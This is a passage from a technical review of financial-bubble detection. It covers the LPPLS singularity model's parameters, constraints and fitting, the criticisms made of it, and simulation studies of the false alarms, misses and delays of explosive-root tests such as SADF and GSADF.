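ln p(t) = A + (tc − t)^m × (B + C cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ))

It describes the expected log price on condition that no crash has happened yet. Actual prices scatter around it. The formula has seven parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| tc | The critical time, when the bubble regime ends |
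| A | The log price at tc if no crash comes first |
| B | The size of the acceleration; −B is how far the log price lies below A one time unit before tc, leaving out the oscillations |
| m | The exponent, which sets how sharply the curve steepens near tc |
| C | The size of the oscillations |
| ω | The speed of the oscillations in logarithmic time |
| φ | The phase, which sets where in its cycle the oscillation is |

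Geraskin and Fantazzini (2011), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Log Periodic Power Laws*, treat A, B, C and φ as little more than units, which leaves m and ω to describe the shape. The size of C relative to B does matter, though. A probability can't be negative, so the hazard can't be either, and the fitted curve must never slope downwards. Graf von Bothmer and Meister showed in 2003 that this requires

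−B × m ≥ |C| × √(m² + ω²)

With B = −0.07, m = 0.5 and ω = 9, C can be at most about 0.004, or 5.5% of the size of B. The early fits did not impose this limit. In the 1999 paper by Johansen and colleagues, the curve for the 1987 Wall Street crash has oscillations equal to 7.4% of the main term, but the limit for its values of m and ω is only about 4.5%. As a result, the fitted curve falls at times, which the theory rules out.

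### Exponentials, hyperbolas and the range of m

The exponent m has to lie between 0 and 1 for the price to be finite at tc while its growth rate becomes infinite, as the table shows. If m is above 0, (tc − t)^m shrinks to zero at tc, and the log price reaches the finite value A. If m is below 1, the slope of the log price, which is proportional to (tc − t)^(m − 1), grows without limit because m − 1 is negative.

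With m = 1 and no oscillation, the formula becomes ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t), which is ordinary exponential growth at a constant rate of −B. The critical time tc then has no meaning, because a change in A can offset any change in tc. For example, if B is −0.01, A = 4.6 with tc = 100 gives the same line as A = 5.6 with tc = 200. So when m is close to 1, many different critical times fit the data almost equally well. With m above 1, growth slows as tc approaches.

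A plain hyperbola, such as 1/(1 − t/2) in the first section, reaches an infinite price. In the JLS theory, the total rise in the log price equals κ times the accumulated hazard, so an infinite price would need an infinite accumulated hazard, and a crash before tc would be certain. Johansen and colleagues reject this because rational traders who knew a crash was certain would act on it in advance, and the bubble could not exist. But one of their variants, in which the hazard rises faster when the price is higher, has this problem. Its price follows a negative power of the time left before tc, which is hyperbolic growth and corresponds to the limit of the LPPLS curve as m falls to 0. In the standard LPPLS curve, only the growth rate is hyperbolic.

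### What the critical time means

Johansen and colleagues define tc as the end of the bubble and the most probable date of the crash. They stress that a crash can come earlier, and that there is some chance of reaching tc without one. Under the model's equations, that chance is e^(−G/κ), where G is the rise in the log price still to come before tc.

In the table's example, G is 0.7 at 100 months before tc and κ is 0.3, so the probability of reaching tc without a crash is about 10%. The crash has about a 69% chance of coming more than 25 months before tc. The last day before tc is still the most likely single day for a crash, at about 0.4% compared with 0.04% for a day at the start, but there are far more early days than late ones. Johansen and colleagues call an early crash unlikely, but this doesn't hold for a price that doubles on the way to tc and would lose 30% in a crash.

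Four months before tc, the remaining rise is only 0.14, so the probability of reaching tc without a crash is about 63%. Someone who fits the model late in the bubble and gets tc right should therefore usually expect no crash. More accurately, tc is the date by which the acceleration must be over. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, describe it as a transition to another regime that may or may not be a crash.

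A critical time (tc) that passes without a crash doesn't refute the theory, which allows a boom to end by settling into slower growth. The estimate of tc may also be wrong. Sornette and colleagues treat it as the true date plus an error, and an analyst can refit the curve and get a later date. Continued acceleration beyond tc would count against a particular fit, since the formula gives no real number there, but it wouldn't refute the theory, because the curve could be fitted with different parameters.

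A crash without a preceding bubble doesn't count against the model either, because Sornette and colleagues restrict it to crashes that arise from within the market. In an earlier study, Johansen and Sornette sorted 49 extreme falls into 25 that followed bubbles, 22 caused by outside events and 2 from Japan's long decline after 1990. Sornette and colleagues put the share of crashes with internal causes at about two-thirds, but the earlier study's counts give 51% (25 of 49), or 61% (19 of 31) for stock indices alone. According to Geraskin and Fantazzini, the evidence for superexponential growth before these falls came from fitting the LPPL curve itself, so the sorting isn't an independent check on the model. A real test needs forecasts that specify in advance a range of dates and the size of fall that counts as a hit.

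### Fitting the curve

Fitting the model means finding the values of its seven parameters that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the log prices. This is hard because the error has many local minima, where no small change to the parameters reduces it even though a better combination exists elsewhere.

A, B and C are linear parameters, because each one only multiplies or adds a fixed shape. Once the other four parameters have values, an ordinary regression finds the best A, B and C in one step. The original procedure therefore had to search over tc, m, ω and φ, and it used trial-and-error search methods that do not guarantee the best answer. Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, removed φ from the search. They split the oscillation into a cosine and a sine:

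C cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ) = C1 cos(ω ln(tc − t)) + C2 sin(ω ln(tc − t))

where C1 = C cos φ and C2 = C sin φ. Both new parameters are linear, so the model now has four linear parameters (A, B, C1, C2) and three nonlinear ones (tc, m, ω). The fit then goes as follows:

1. Choose a window of prices and a trial value of tc after the end of the window.
2. Choose trial values of m and ω, and find the best A, B, C1 and C2 by regression.
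3. Adjust m and ω until the error stops falling.
4. Repeat for other values of tc and keep the one with the smallest error.

Filimonov and Sornette tested this method on the Shanghai Composite index from 1999 to 2011, using moving six-month windows and values of tc up to 90 days ahead. They never found more than three clearly distinct local minima for any given tc, so a standard search can find the best fit. This makes the fit easier to reproduce, which answers a fair criticism of the early work, but it doesn't show that the best fit describes a bubble. Filimonov and Sornette warn that fitting the formula always gives some result. Later sections cover how often it fits series that contain no bubble.

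The analyst must also choose between fitting the price and fitting its logarithm. The logarithm is right if the size of a crash is proportional to the price. The raw price is right if the size of a crash is proportional to the price's excess over fundamental value, and the price has risen only a little compared with that excess. Brée and Joseph point out that a price that has more than doubled can't have risen so little unless the fundamental value is negative. Earlier studies covered eight bubbles in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index. The index had more than doubled in six of them, but the researchers still used the raw price for five of those six.

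### Windows, filters and the confidence indicator

The fit depends on where the data window starts, and nobody knows exactly when a bubble begins. Sornette and colleagues show this with the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash. The formula fitted from January 1980 follows prices until 1985 but is completely out of step with them for the last two years before the crash. The formula fitted from July 1985 matches those two years but not the earlier ones. An extended formula with two more parameters fits the whole period. Researchers in the early studies normally started the window at the lowest point after the previous crash, but Brée and Joseph found that these researchers had moved the start forward by between two months and about three years for four of the eight Hang Seng bubbles. They had good reasons in two of those cases, but a forecaster working in real time would need a rule for choosing the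 start.

Sornette and colleagues now recommend fitting the model to many windows with different start dates and reporting the spread of the resulting critical times (tc). They also create artificial price series by shuffling the gaps between the data and the fitted curve, for instance in blocks of 25 days, and refit the curve to each series. This shows how much tc moves when only the noise changes.

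The analyst then discards fits with implausible parameters. Filimonov and Sornette use these filters:

- m between 0.1 and 0.9
- ω between 6 and 13
- B below 0
- |C| below 1

The condition on B and the requirement that m lie between 0 and 1 come from the theory. The narrower limits come from a collection of past bubbles, most of which Sornette and his co-authors had studied. Filimonov and Sornette explain that a very fast oscillation would fit random noise and a very slow one would become part of the trend. The limit on C is meant to keep the hazard positive, but it is far too loose for the formula as they write it. In the example above, the hazard stays positive only if C is below about 0.004. The inequality that Graf von Bothmer and Meister derived does keep the hazard positive, and Sornette and colleagues include it among the basic filters.

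The limits have changed over time. Brée and Joseph quote earlier ranges from Johansen (2003) of 0.33 ± 0.18 for m (0.15 to 0.51) and 6.36 ± 1.56 for ω (4.80 to 7.92). A fit with m = 0.7 and ω = 10 passes only the newer limits. The 1985 fall of the dollar against the Swiss franc, one of the cases in the 1999 paper, has ω = 5.2, which is inside the older range but outside the newer one. The limits describe only past bubbles, so judging how much a pass means also requires knowing how often ordinary price series pass.

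Analysts summarise the results in a confidence indicator, the share of windows whose fits pass all the filters. Suppose an analyst fits windows that end today and start between 125 and 750 trading days ago, at intervals of 5 days. If 38 of these 126 windows pass, the indicator is 0.30. This is not the probability of a bubble. The windows share most of their data, so they aren't 126 independent pieces of evidence, and loosening a filter can raise the indicator without any change in prices. How strongly an indicator of 0.30 supports a bubble depends on how often bubble-free series reach that value.

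### The dispute over the mechanism

Brée and Joseph make the most direct objection to the theory. Since the hazard can't be negative, the fitted curve must never fall, but it falls some of the time in 18 of 30 cases published by Johansen and Sornette. They conclude that the no-arbitrage condition, which ties the price to the hazard, can't be the mechanism behind those fits. Sornette and colleagues call this "well taken and convincing". They suggest that some bubbles obey the condition and others don't, and that a theory with a hierarchy of crashes might explain the exceptions. They also point out that random noise can make actual prices fall for a while, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the fitted curve is meant to show the expected price.

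If many bubbles don't obey the condition, the derivation doesn't explain why their prices follow the formula, and the LPPLS curve is only a description of them, useful only if it forecasts well. Requiring a positive hazard doesn't make the model a reliable predictor of crashes. Graf von Bothmer and Meister applied this requirement, together with limits on ω, to the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000, and the model signalled a crash in only 65 of the 229 windows that a crash followed within a year.

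In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), the economist James Feigenbaum pointed out that the expected price stays constant only if traders don't mind risk. If they are risk-averse, the price also depends on how much they value money in different circumstances, which changes over time in ways that could disrupt the oscillations. Johansen and colleagues had already argued that a fixed level of risk aversion doesn't change the shape of the price path, and Sornette and Johansen later brought in a more general form of risk aversion. In his rejoinder, *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), Feigenbaum accepted that this probably works for one rational trader. But he argued that for many different rational traders, Sornette and Johansen assume a market equilibrium containing such a bubble, when they need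 to prove that one exists. The theory doesn't model how noise traders' orders set the price, so it gives no way to check whether such an equilibrium exists.

Feigenbaum also noted that, under the theory, no strategy based on the oscillations can earn more than zero on average, because rational traders already know the hazard and the price reflects it. Johansen and colleagues agree that forecasting is useless to the traders in their model. If forecasts from the LPPLS curve did make money reliably, this would be evidence that the curve is useful and that the no-arbitrage part of the theory is wrong.

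His test used daily changes in the log of the S&P 500, rather than its level, because fitting a smooth curve to the level of a random walk can produce convincing patterns by chance. If the expected price oscillates, the expected changes should too. From January 1980 to September 1987, the oscillation was statistically significant at the 5% level. When he left out the last year, 25% of simulated random walks showed an oscillation at least as strong, and the best fit predicted a crash in June 1986, more than a year early. The acceleration term was not significant even with all the data, since 30% of random walks matched it.

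In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen objected that Feigenbaum had removed the 15% of the data closest to the critical point, where the signal should be strongest. This is a reasonable objection to using his test as evidence against the theory, because a weak test will often miss a real effect. But anyone who wants a year's warning has only the data that Feigenbaum used. Sornette and Johansen blamed the weak acceleration term on the difficulty of measuring a trend in very noisy data, which forecasters face too.

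According to Geraskin and Fantazzini, Chang and Feigenbaum (2006) used returns to compare the JLS model with one that had no log-periodic structure, and the simpler model did better. One problem is that the original theory adds a random walk to the curve. Prices can therefore drift further from the curve over time, so fitting it to price levels gives unreliable estimates even if the theory is true. Lin, Ren and Sornette responded with a version in which prices tend to return to the curve. Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, write this as a rule that closes a fixed share of the gap each day. If the share is 5% and the price is 10% above the curve, the expected gap the next day is 9.5%. Fitting price levels then makes sense, if real prices do return to the curve. Sornette and colleagues cite evidence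 that the gaps in fitted bubbles behave this way, but a least-squares fit already keeps the curve close to the prices, so small, short-lived gaps are weaker evidence than they look.

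## Explosive-root tests on simulated data: false alarms, misses and delays

Economists still disagree about which booms in real markets were bubbles, so nobody can say with confidence whether a bubble test classified them correctly. In a simulation, researchers build the series themselves and know whether it contains an explosive stretch and when that stretch begins and ends. They can run a test on thousands of such series, count its false alarms and misses, and measure its delays. With 5,000 series, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% is accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But the results apply only to series that resemble the simulated ones, so they depend heavily on the kind of bubble the researchers chose to build.

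### False alarms on plain random walks

Phillips and colleagues first tried the easiest case, random walks with negligible drift, shocks of constant size and no momentum. They ran the GSADF test at the 5% level and compared four ways of choosing the number of ψ terms, which allow for momentum: using none, always using three, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra terms, and starting from twelve and testing whether each term is statistically significant.

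| Observations | No ψ terms | Three ψ terms | Chosen by BIC | Chosen by significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 37.8% |
| 200 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 55.7% |
| 400 | 5.9% | 3.7% | 13.1% | 79.0% |

The false-alarm rates in the last column are high because of the short windows. The minimum window was always 40 observations, which with twelve ψ terms leaves only 27 usable changes for estimating 14 coefficients, so the resulting ratios are erratic. The GSADF statistic is the largest of 1,891 ratios in a sample of 100 and of 65,341 in a sample of 400, so a longer sample is more likely to produce a large ratio by chance. SADF searches far fewer windows, and its false-alarm rate under the same rule was between 11.5% and 13.7%.

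Choosing the terms by significance also lowered the test's power. In samples of 200 that contained bubbles, the GSADF test found one in 66.1% of cases with this rule and 78.6% without any ψ terms. With this rule, it reported a bubble in 56% of the series that had none, so it is close to useless for telling the two kinds of series apart.

None of these random walks had any momentum, so the ψ terms were unnecessary and the table measures the harm they do in that case. It supports the advice to use a small fixed number of terms, but it doesn't show whether three are enough for a series with strong momentum.

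### Which bubbles the tests find

To measure power, Phillips and colleagues used the Evans model, in which a bubble repeatedly grows and collapses. In samples of 100, 200 and 400 months, the GSADF test found a bubble in 55.6%, 83.3% and 97.7% of series, and the SADF test in 50.9%, 69.9% and 83.2%. The gap is widest in the longest samples because they usually contain several collapses, which make later bubbles harder for SADF to detect.

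The 97.7% is the chance of finding at least one bubble in a series that usually has several, so the chance of finding any particular bubble is lower. The simulated bubbles also grow unusually fast. With the monthly settings, a bubble grows by about 1.5% a month while it is small. Once it passes a threshold, it grows by about 19% a month, with a 15% chance of collapsing each month. At that pace it doubles in four months, which stock-market booms rarely do.

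Lowering the required return from about 2.6% to 1% a month reduced GSADF's power from 99.3% to 91.0%. The growth rate of a large bubble only fell from about 21% to 19% a month, because most of that growth compensates buyers for the risk of a collapse. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about bubbles that grow by a few percent a month.

A second set of simulations more closely resembles a single stock-market boom. Each series has 100 observations, starts at 100, and has shocks with a standard deviation of 6.79, which matches the price-dividend ratio of the S&P 500. During the bubble the root is 1.063. The table gives the share of series in which the BSADF procedure marked an episode.

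| Start of bubble | Lasts 10 observations | Lasts 15 | Lasts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 20 | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| Observation 40 | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Observation 60 | 79% | 90% | 95% |

A bubble's length affects detection more than its position in the sample does. The older procedure, which uses only windows that start at the first observation, detected bubbles 2 to 8 percentage points less often in every case tested.

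These shares somewhat overstate how often the procedures detect the bubble, since a series counts as a success if the procedure marks an episode anywhere, even before the bubble begins. Among the series with at least one marked episode, the BSADF procedure marked between 1.22 and 1.26 episodes on average, although each series contained exactly one. If no series had more than two, roughly one in four of these series had a false extra episode. The older procedure's average rose from about 1.04 for the earliest bubbles to 1.30 for the latest, probably because a late bubble leaves a longer quiet stretch beforehand in which false alarms can occur.

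When each series had two bubbles, the older procedure behaved as the theory predicts. It marked an average of 1.05 episodes when a bubble of 20 observations came before one of 10, and 1.71 when the order was reversed. The BSADF procedure marked 1.83 and 1.86 in the same two cases. Because it tends to mark extra episodes, it probably marked one real bubble and one false one in some of these series.

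Homm and Breitung (2010), in *Testing for Speculative Bubbles in Stock Markets*, ranked the tests differently. They treated the problem as finding an unknown date at which a random walk turns explosive. A "Chow-type" test, which estimates a separate root for the data after each possible date of change, had the highest power in their simulations and also estimated the date reliably. The rankings differ because the Chow-type test assumes that the explosive stretch lasts until the data end. According to Skrobotov, it outperforms SADF when that is true, but SADF does better when the bubble has already burst. Phillips and colleagues, discussing the same simulations, report that SADF was the strongest test for bubbles that collapse periodically.

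An analyst watching an ongoing boom might therefore do better with the Chow-type test, but usually can't be sure that the boom hasn't ended. Harvey and co-authors suggested in 2015 running both tests and reporting a bubble if either rejects the null. Two independent 5% tests would produce at least one false alarm 9.75% of the time, so their method raises both critical values to bring the combined rate back to 5%. This makes each test slightly less sensitive than it would be alone.

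### How late the alarm comes

An explosive stretch starts slowly. In the single-bubble simulations, the first explosive step from a level of 100 adds about 6.3 on average, slightly less than a typical shock. Suppose an analyst knew the start date and the size of the shocks, and only had to check whether the series had risen further than 95% of random walks would. On average, the series would pass that mark after 3 observations, or after 21 if the root were 1.02 instead of 1.063. A real test has to find the start date and estimate the size of the shocks, so it will usually take longer.

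The table of detection rates also gives a rough minimum for the delay. For its first ten observations, a 20-observation bubble looks just like a 10-observation one. Of the series with a 10-observation bubble starting at observation 40, 19% set off no alarm at any date, so about 19% or more of the 20-observation bubbles must still have been undetected halfway through. Only 4% of the 20-observation bubbles were never detected, so about 15% or more had their first alarm after the halfway point. The true delays are probably longer, because some of the series counted as detected had a false alarm before the bubble started.

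Even a prompt alarm gives limited information about the stage a bubble has reached. In *Green Bubbles*, Vriz and Grossi (2024) simulated bubbles to compare the SADF family with a change-point method, which looks for any shift in the distribution of returns. They kept the SADF family to spot "euphoric moments" and chose the change-point method to divide a bubble into formation, burst and decline.

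### One threshold at every date

The false-alarm rates in the first table are for a single GSADF test on the whole series. Date-stamping compares BSADF with a separate threshold at every date, which produces many more false alarms.

Phillips and colleagues take the threshold for each date from the SADF test on the data up to that date. In a series of 400 months with a minimum window of 40, the 5% threshold in month 400 is 1.50. The GSADF statistic is the largest BSADF value over all 361 dates, and its 5% critical value is 2.21.

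If a series has no bubble and BSADF has a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold at each date, it will do so in 18 of the 361 months on average. Neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so these false alarms cluster. Many bubble-free series have none, and a few have runs long enough to look like real episodes. Discarding runs of one or two months won't remove those longer ones.

In simulations without a bubble, the largest BSADF value exceeds 1.97 in 10% of series, 2.21 in 5% and 2.71 in 1%. Extrapolating to 1.50 suggests that BSADF would cross that level at some point in about 30% of bubble-free series. The false-alarm rate is probably higher, because thresholds are lower at earlier dates, where fewer windows are available.

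Using a threshold of 2.21 at every date lowers the false-alarm rate to 5% for the whole 400 months, but it delays detection. If BSADF takes the values 1.2, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 over the first six months of a real bubble, it crosses 1.50 in the second month and 2.21 in the fifth. If the bubble bursts after the fourth month, the stricter rule misses it.

The bootstrap that Phillips and Shi proposed in 2018 can hold the false-alarm rate at 5% over a chosen span, such as two years. A decade contains five two-year spans, so if the spans were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a bubble-free decade would be about 23%. This may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but a regulator who plans to raise interest rates in response would want a stricter rule.

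### When volatility rises

Changes in volatility are the best-documented cause of false alarms. *Tests for Explosive Financial Bubbles in the Presence of Non-stationary Volatility* (Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues, 2015) applied the SADF test at the 5% level to simulated random walks that had no bubbles, but in which the standard deviation of the shocks changed during the sample.

When the standard deviation jumped sixfold, the test gave a false alarm in about 70% of series, whether the jump came 30%, 50% or 70% of the way through. A temporary rise in the middle fifth of the sample had a very similar effect. When volatility climbed steadily to six times its starting level, the false-alarm rate was still above 40%. Falls in volatility did not raise the rate, and if anything lowered it to slightly below 5%.

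This lopsided result probably arises because the regression uses one estimate of the typical shock for the whole window. Suppose a window contains 100 calm months with a standard deviation of 1, followed by 10 turbulent months with a standard deviation of 6. The average variance is about 4.2, so the estimated standard deviation is about 2. A move of 6 is ordinary in the turbulent months but looks like a move of three standard deviations, and a few of these in the same direction look like explosive growth. If the turbulent months come first, the regression overestimates the size of the recent shocks and is less likely to signal explosive growth.

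A sixfold rise in the standard deviation is extreme. Harvey and colleagues cite studies of stock indices in which the variance differed between periods by a factor of about ten, or about 3.2 in the standard deviation. But the false-alarm rate climbs quickly as this ratio increases, so rises of about 3.2 times also make the standard critical values unreliable. Harvey and colleagues expect the same problem in the GSADF test and in the estimated bubble dates, since both use the same regressions.

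Their wild bootstrap, which gives the artificial series the same pattern of volatility as the real one, mostly solves this. In samples of 200 it kept the false-alarm rate close to 5%, though slightly above it when volatility rose. To check how much power the bootstrap loses, they simulated explosive stretches with roots between 1.02 and 1.08 that lasted for the middle fifth of the sample. They compared it with the ordinary test after adjusting that test's critical value to give the same false-alarm rate, which is possible only when the true volatility pattern is known. The two had almost the same power. Rising volatility reduces the power of both, because larger shocks make a bubble harder to detect.

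In principle, a bubble can reduce the power of the bootstrap test. The artificial series are built from the observed price changes, which include the bubble's growth, so a strong bubble raises the critical value that the test statistic must exceed. Harvey and colleagues therefore tried a second version that estimates the bubble and removes it before building the artificial series. This version had no clear advantage in power and gave slightly more false alarms, so they recommend the simpler one.

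Other repairs change the test instead of the critical value. In *Testing explosive bubbles with time-varying volatility*, Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2018) weight each observation by the estimated volatility at that date, so that turbulent months count less. This can give much greater power than the standard test. But according to Skrobotov, neither test is better for every pattern of volatility, and the weighted test sometimes detects a stronger bubble less often than a weaker one. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu therefore also suggest using the two tests together.

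In 2020, Kurozumi and co-authors instead sampled the series at longer intervals when it was calm and shorter ones when it was volatile, so that every step had about the same variance. The ordinary critical values then apply without a bootstrap. In their simulations, no test was best in all cases, but theirs controlled false alarms well compared with the others.

Most of these repairs assume that volatility does not depend on the price. In share markets, a fall in price tends to raise volatility more than a rise of the same size, which economists call the leverage effect. Vriz and Grossi cite simulations by Monschang and Wilfling in which this effect pushed the false-alarm rates of most SADF-type tests well away from their intended level, including some of the versions designed for changing volatility. A bootstrapped test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% may therefore have a different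 actual rate.

### Momentum and long memory

Changes in a random walk are independent, but real price changes are often related to earlier ones. If each change carries over half of the previous change, a shock of 1 eventually moves the series by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. The series then makes longer runs in one direction than a random walk with the same shocks, and a test on a short window can falsely detect an explosive root during such a run.

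The ψ terms should account for this momentum in the test itself, but the wild bootstrap removes it from the artificial series. This is harmless in long samples if the test on the real data includes enough ψ terms. In short samples, the artificial series may fluctuate too little to give the right critical value.

Pedersen and Schütte proposed a remedy in 2020, which Skrobotov describes as a "sieve" version of the bootstrap. The researcher estimates how each change depends on the previous ones, scrambles only the unexplained part, and then adds the estimated dependence back into the artificial series. This brings the false-alarm rate closer to its target, but it requires estimating another set of coefficients, which is hard with a few dozen observations.

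Long memory is harder to correct for, because no small number of ψ terms can capture it. According to Skrobotov, Lui found that it makes the SADF statistic grow in proportion to T^d, where T is the number of observations and d, between 0 and 0.5, measures the strength of the memory. With d = 0.4, a sample ten times as long gives a statistic about 2.5 times as large, even though the series has no bubble. The critical value hardly changes with sample size, so more data makes false alarms more likely.

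The critical values in Lui's repaired test depend on an estimate of d, so an analyst who underestimates d will still get too many false alarms. The repair may also make the test miss more real bubbles, because a bubble makes price changes more persistent, which could raise the estimate of d and therefore the critical value.

### A break in the drift

A one-off increase in the growth rate can also produce a false alarm for an explosive root. In the log values 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 from the first section, the gains are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The larger gains come at higher levels, so regressing the gains on the level gives a slope of 0.18. The ADF statistic is about 3.1, above the 1% critical value of 2.71 that Phillips and colleagues give for the GSADF test with 400 observations.

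Six gains without noise are far too few for a proper test, but the same thing happens in longer series if the change in growth is large compared with the shocks. The regression cannot represent a step in the gains, so its best fit is a positive slope. After six more periods at the new pace, the slope falls to 0.05, but the ADF statistic is still about 3.05 because the slope's standard error has also shrunk. Windows that start after the break have a slope of 0, but they don't lower the GSADF and BSADF statistics, which take the largest value across windows.

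A break like this in share prices can come from fundamentals. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a rise in expected dividends, which moves the price to a new level.

Skrobotov reports that Sollis, who identified the problem in 2016, discussed remedies that first estimate the date of the break and then allow for it in the test. These should work well when a long stretch of data follows the break. They are much less useful shortly after it, because either a break or a bubble could explain the first few large gains. If the analyst attributes those gains to a break, the test loses the best evidence of a bubble that has just started, and if not, the test may report a bubble that doesn't exist.

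## Singularity fits on simulated data: false signatures and unstable critical times

An explosive-root test checks only whether a series is explosive. An LPPLS fit also estimates a future date, the critical time, so it can go wrong in more ways. It can find the model's signature, an accelerating curve with quickening oscillations, in a series that has no bubble. It can detect a real bubble but get the critical time wrong. Its results can also change when the analyst starts or ends the data at a different point.

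### Signatures in series without a bubble

Researchers often support an LPPLS fit by testing whether the gaps between the fitted curve and the actual prices keep returning to zero, usually with the ordinary ADF test for a root below 1. If the gaps pass, they conclude that prices follow the curve. Grobys (2025), in *Log-periodicity*, measured how often the gaps pass this test by chance.

Grobys built artificial price series from the monthly returns of the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2022. For each one, he drew as many returns as in the real data, at random and with replacement, and compounded them into a price. These series have about the same average growth as the real index and the same kinds of extreme months, but in random order, so any acceleration or oscillation is a coincidence. He made 1,000 of them, and did the same with daily S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 1986 and daily gold futures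 returns from December 2015 to November 2024. He then fitted the LPPLS formula to every series and tested the gaps between the fit and the series against the published ADF critical values.

| Source of returns | False signatures at the 1% level | False signatures at the 5% level | Artificial series with a statistic at least as strong as the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, monthly | 84.8% | 96.9% | 59.6% |
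| S&P 500, daily | 82.8% | 95.9% | 81.3% |
| Gold futures, daily | 81.0% | 94.7% | 5.8% |

The first two columns should show about 1% and 5%. The published critical values apply to raw data, not to the gaps between a series and the curve fitted to it. A least-squares fit with seven adjustable parameters stays close to almost any series, so these gaps swing back and forth across zero whether or not the formula describes the prices. The published 1% critical value is −2.57, but judging by the simulated series, it should be about −5.2 for these gaps.

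The last column compares each fit with fits to artificial random series. Both S&P 500 fits pass the usual test, but most of the artificial series did at least as well. One of the two is the fit to daily data leading up to 1987, the model's best-known case. Only gold comes close to significance in this comparison.

Drawing months one at a time also breaks up clusters of volatile months. Grobys therefore repeated the monthly exercise with blocks averaging 13 consecutive months and got similar results. For comparison, he ran a right-tailed ADF test on the artificial S&P 500 prices, using critical values from random walks without drift. At the 1% level, it gave false alarms in 13% of the monthly series and 8.7% of the daily ones. Both rates are too high, and the drift in share prices is a likely reason, but they are far below the rate for the LPPLS gaps.

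However, the 80% figures describe one step of the procedure. Grobys forced each fit to keep its parameters within set ranges, whereas an analyst who uses filters discards fits that fall outside them. Half of the fits to monthly artificial series had an ω of 5.88 or less, so the usual lower limit of 6 would have removed more than half of them. Grobys reports that Lin, Ren and Sornette found in 2014 that only 0.2% of artificial series both satisfied the parameter limits and passed the test on the gaps. They generated their series with a GARCH model, a standard formula for clustered volatility. Grobys attributes the low rate to GARCH imitating real markets poorly, but the filtering probably explains much of the difference. A user of the confidence indicator needs the false-alarm rate for filtered fits on reshuffled real returns, which neither the 80% figures nor the 0.2% figure measures.

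Other researchers look for the oscillations directly. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025), a study of Iranian share prices before a correction in 2023, subtracts the fitted acceleration from the log price and measures the strength of each frequency in the remainder. It then compares the strongest frequency with results from four kinds of artificial series. Such a comparison is fair only if the researcher also refits the critical time and the acceleration to each artificial series, because the fitting can create part of the pattern.

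### A Bayesian test on the 1987 crash

*A Bayesian Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (Chang and Feigenbaum, 2004) compares the JLS model with a random walk with constant drift, using daily S&P 500 returns from January 1983 to 16 October 1987, the last trading day before the crash. A Bayesian comparison gives each parameter a range of plausible values, called a prior, and averages the probability of the observed data over that range. The Bayes factor is one model's average divided by the other's. If it is 3, someone who thought the two models equally likely beforehand should now favour the first by 3 to 1.

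With a wide prior, the Bayes factor for the JLS model was 0.75, so a reader who initially gave the model a 50% probability would lower it to about 43%. With a narrow prior centred on the values of B, m and tc from ordinary curve-fitting, the Bayes factor fell to about 0.014, although this prior should have helped the JLS model if those values were right.

These figures use only the returns before the crash. The JLS model also gives the probability of a crash on each day, so Chang and Feigenbaum added the crash of 19 October to the data. They gave the rival model a constant crash probability of 1 in 9,190 per trading day. With the wide prior, the Bayes factor rose to 1.96, which would raise a 50% probability for the JLS model to about 66%. With the narrow prior, it was still only about 0.14.

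The modest gain came from the crash's timing. With the wide prior, the data barely changed the estimates of the speed, size and phase of the oscillations. The average ω, for example, went from 6.40 to 6.43, with the same spread. The returns therefore contained almost no information about the oscillations that the model was designed to explain.

This analysis is evidence against the claim that expected returns oscillate, and weak evidence that crash risk rose before October 1987. It covers only one bubble, and Chang and Feigenbaum point out that studying many bubbles could reveal more about ω if it is similar in all of them. They also leave open whether price oscillations might warn of crashes for some reason other than the JLS mechanism.

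### Why the data barely determine the critical time

Even when a bubble is real, several LPPLS curves with different critical times can fit the same prices almost equally well. Take the smooth curve from the earlier example, which reaches a price of 100 at the critical time with m = 0.5. Put its critical time at month 100 and suppose that an analyst has data up to month 60. Two other curves pass through the same prices at months 0, 30 and 60:

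- ln p = 4.336 − 0.0242 × (80 − t)^0.657
- ln p = 4.605 − 0.07 × (100 − t)^0.5
- ln p = 6.382 − 0.940 × (140 − t)^0.196

| Month | tc = 80, m = 0.66 | tc = 100, m = 0.50 | tc = 140, m = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 30 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 45 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| 60 (last data) | 64.2 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 70 | 68.4 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| 80 | 76.4 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| 100 | no meaning | 100 | 85.1 |
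| 140 | no meaning | no meaning | 591 |

Up to month 60, the three curves stay within about 0.1% of each other, while a stock index often moves by several percent in a month. Their critical times are 20, 40 and 80 months after the last observation, and all three values of m pass the usual filter. Ten months after the last observation, the curves still differ by only 0.6%. The curve with the earliest critical time ends at a price of 76, and the one with the latest ends at 591.

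The oscillations may not settle the choice between candidate critical times, because a change in ω can compensate for a change in tc. Near a date t, one oscillation lasts about 2π × (tc − t)/ω. This is about 39 months both with 40 months left until tc and ω = 6.5, and with 80 months left and ω = 13. Both values of ω pass the filter.

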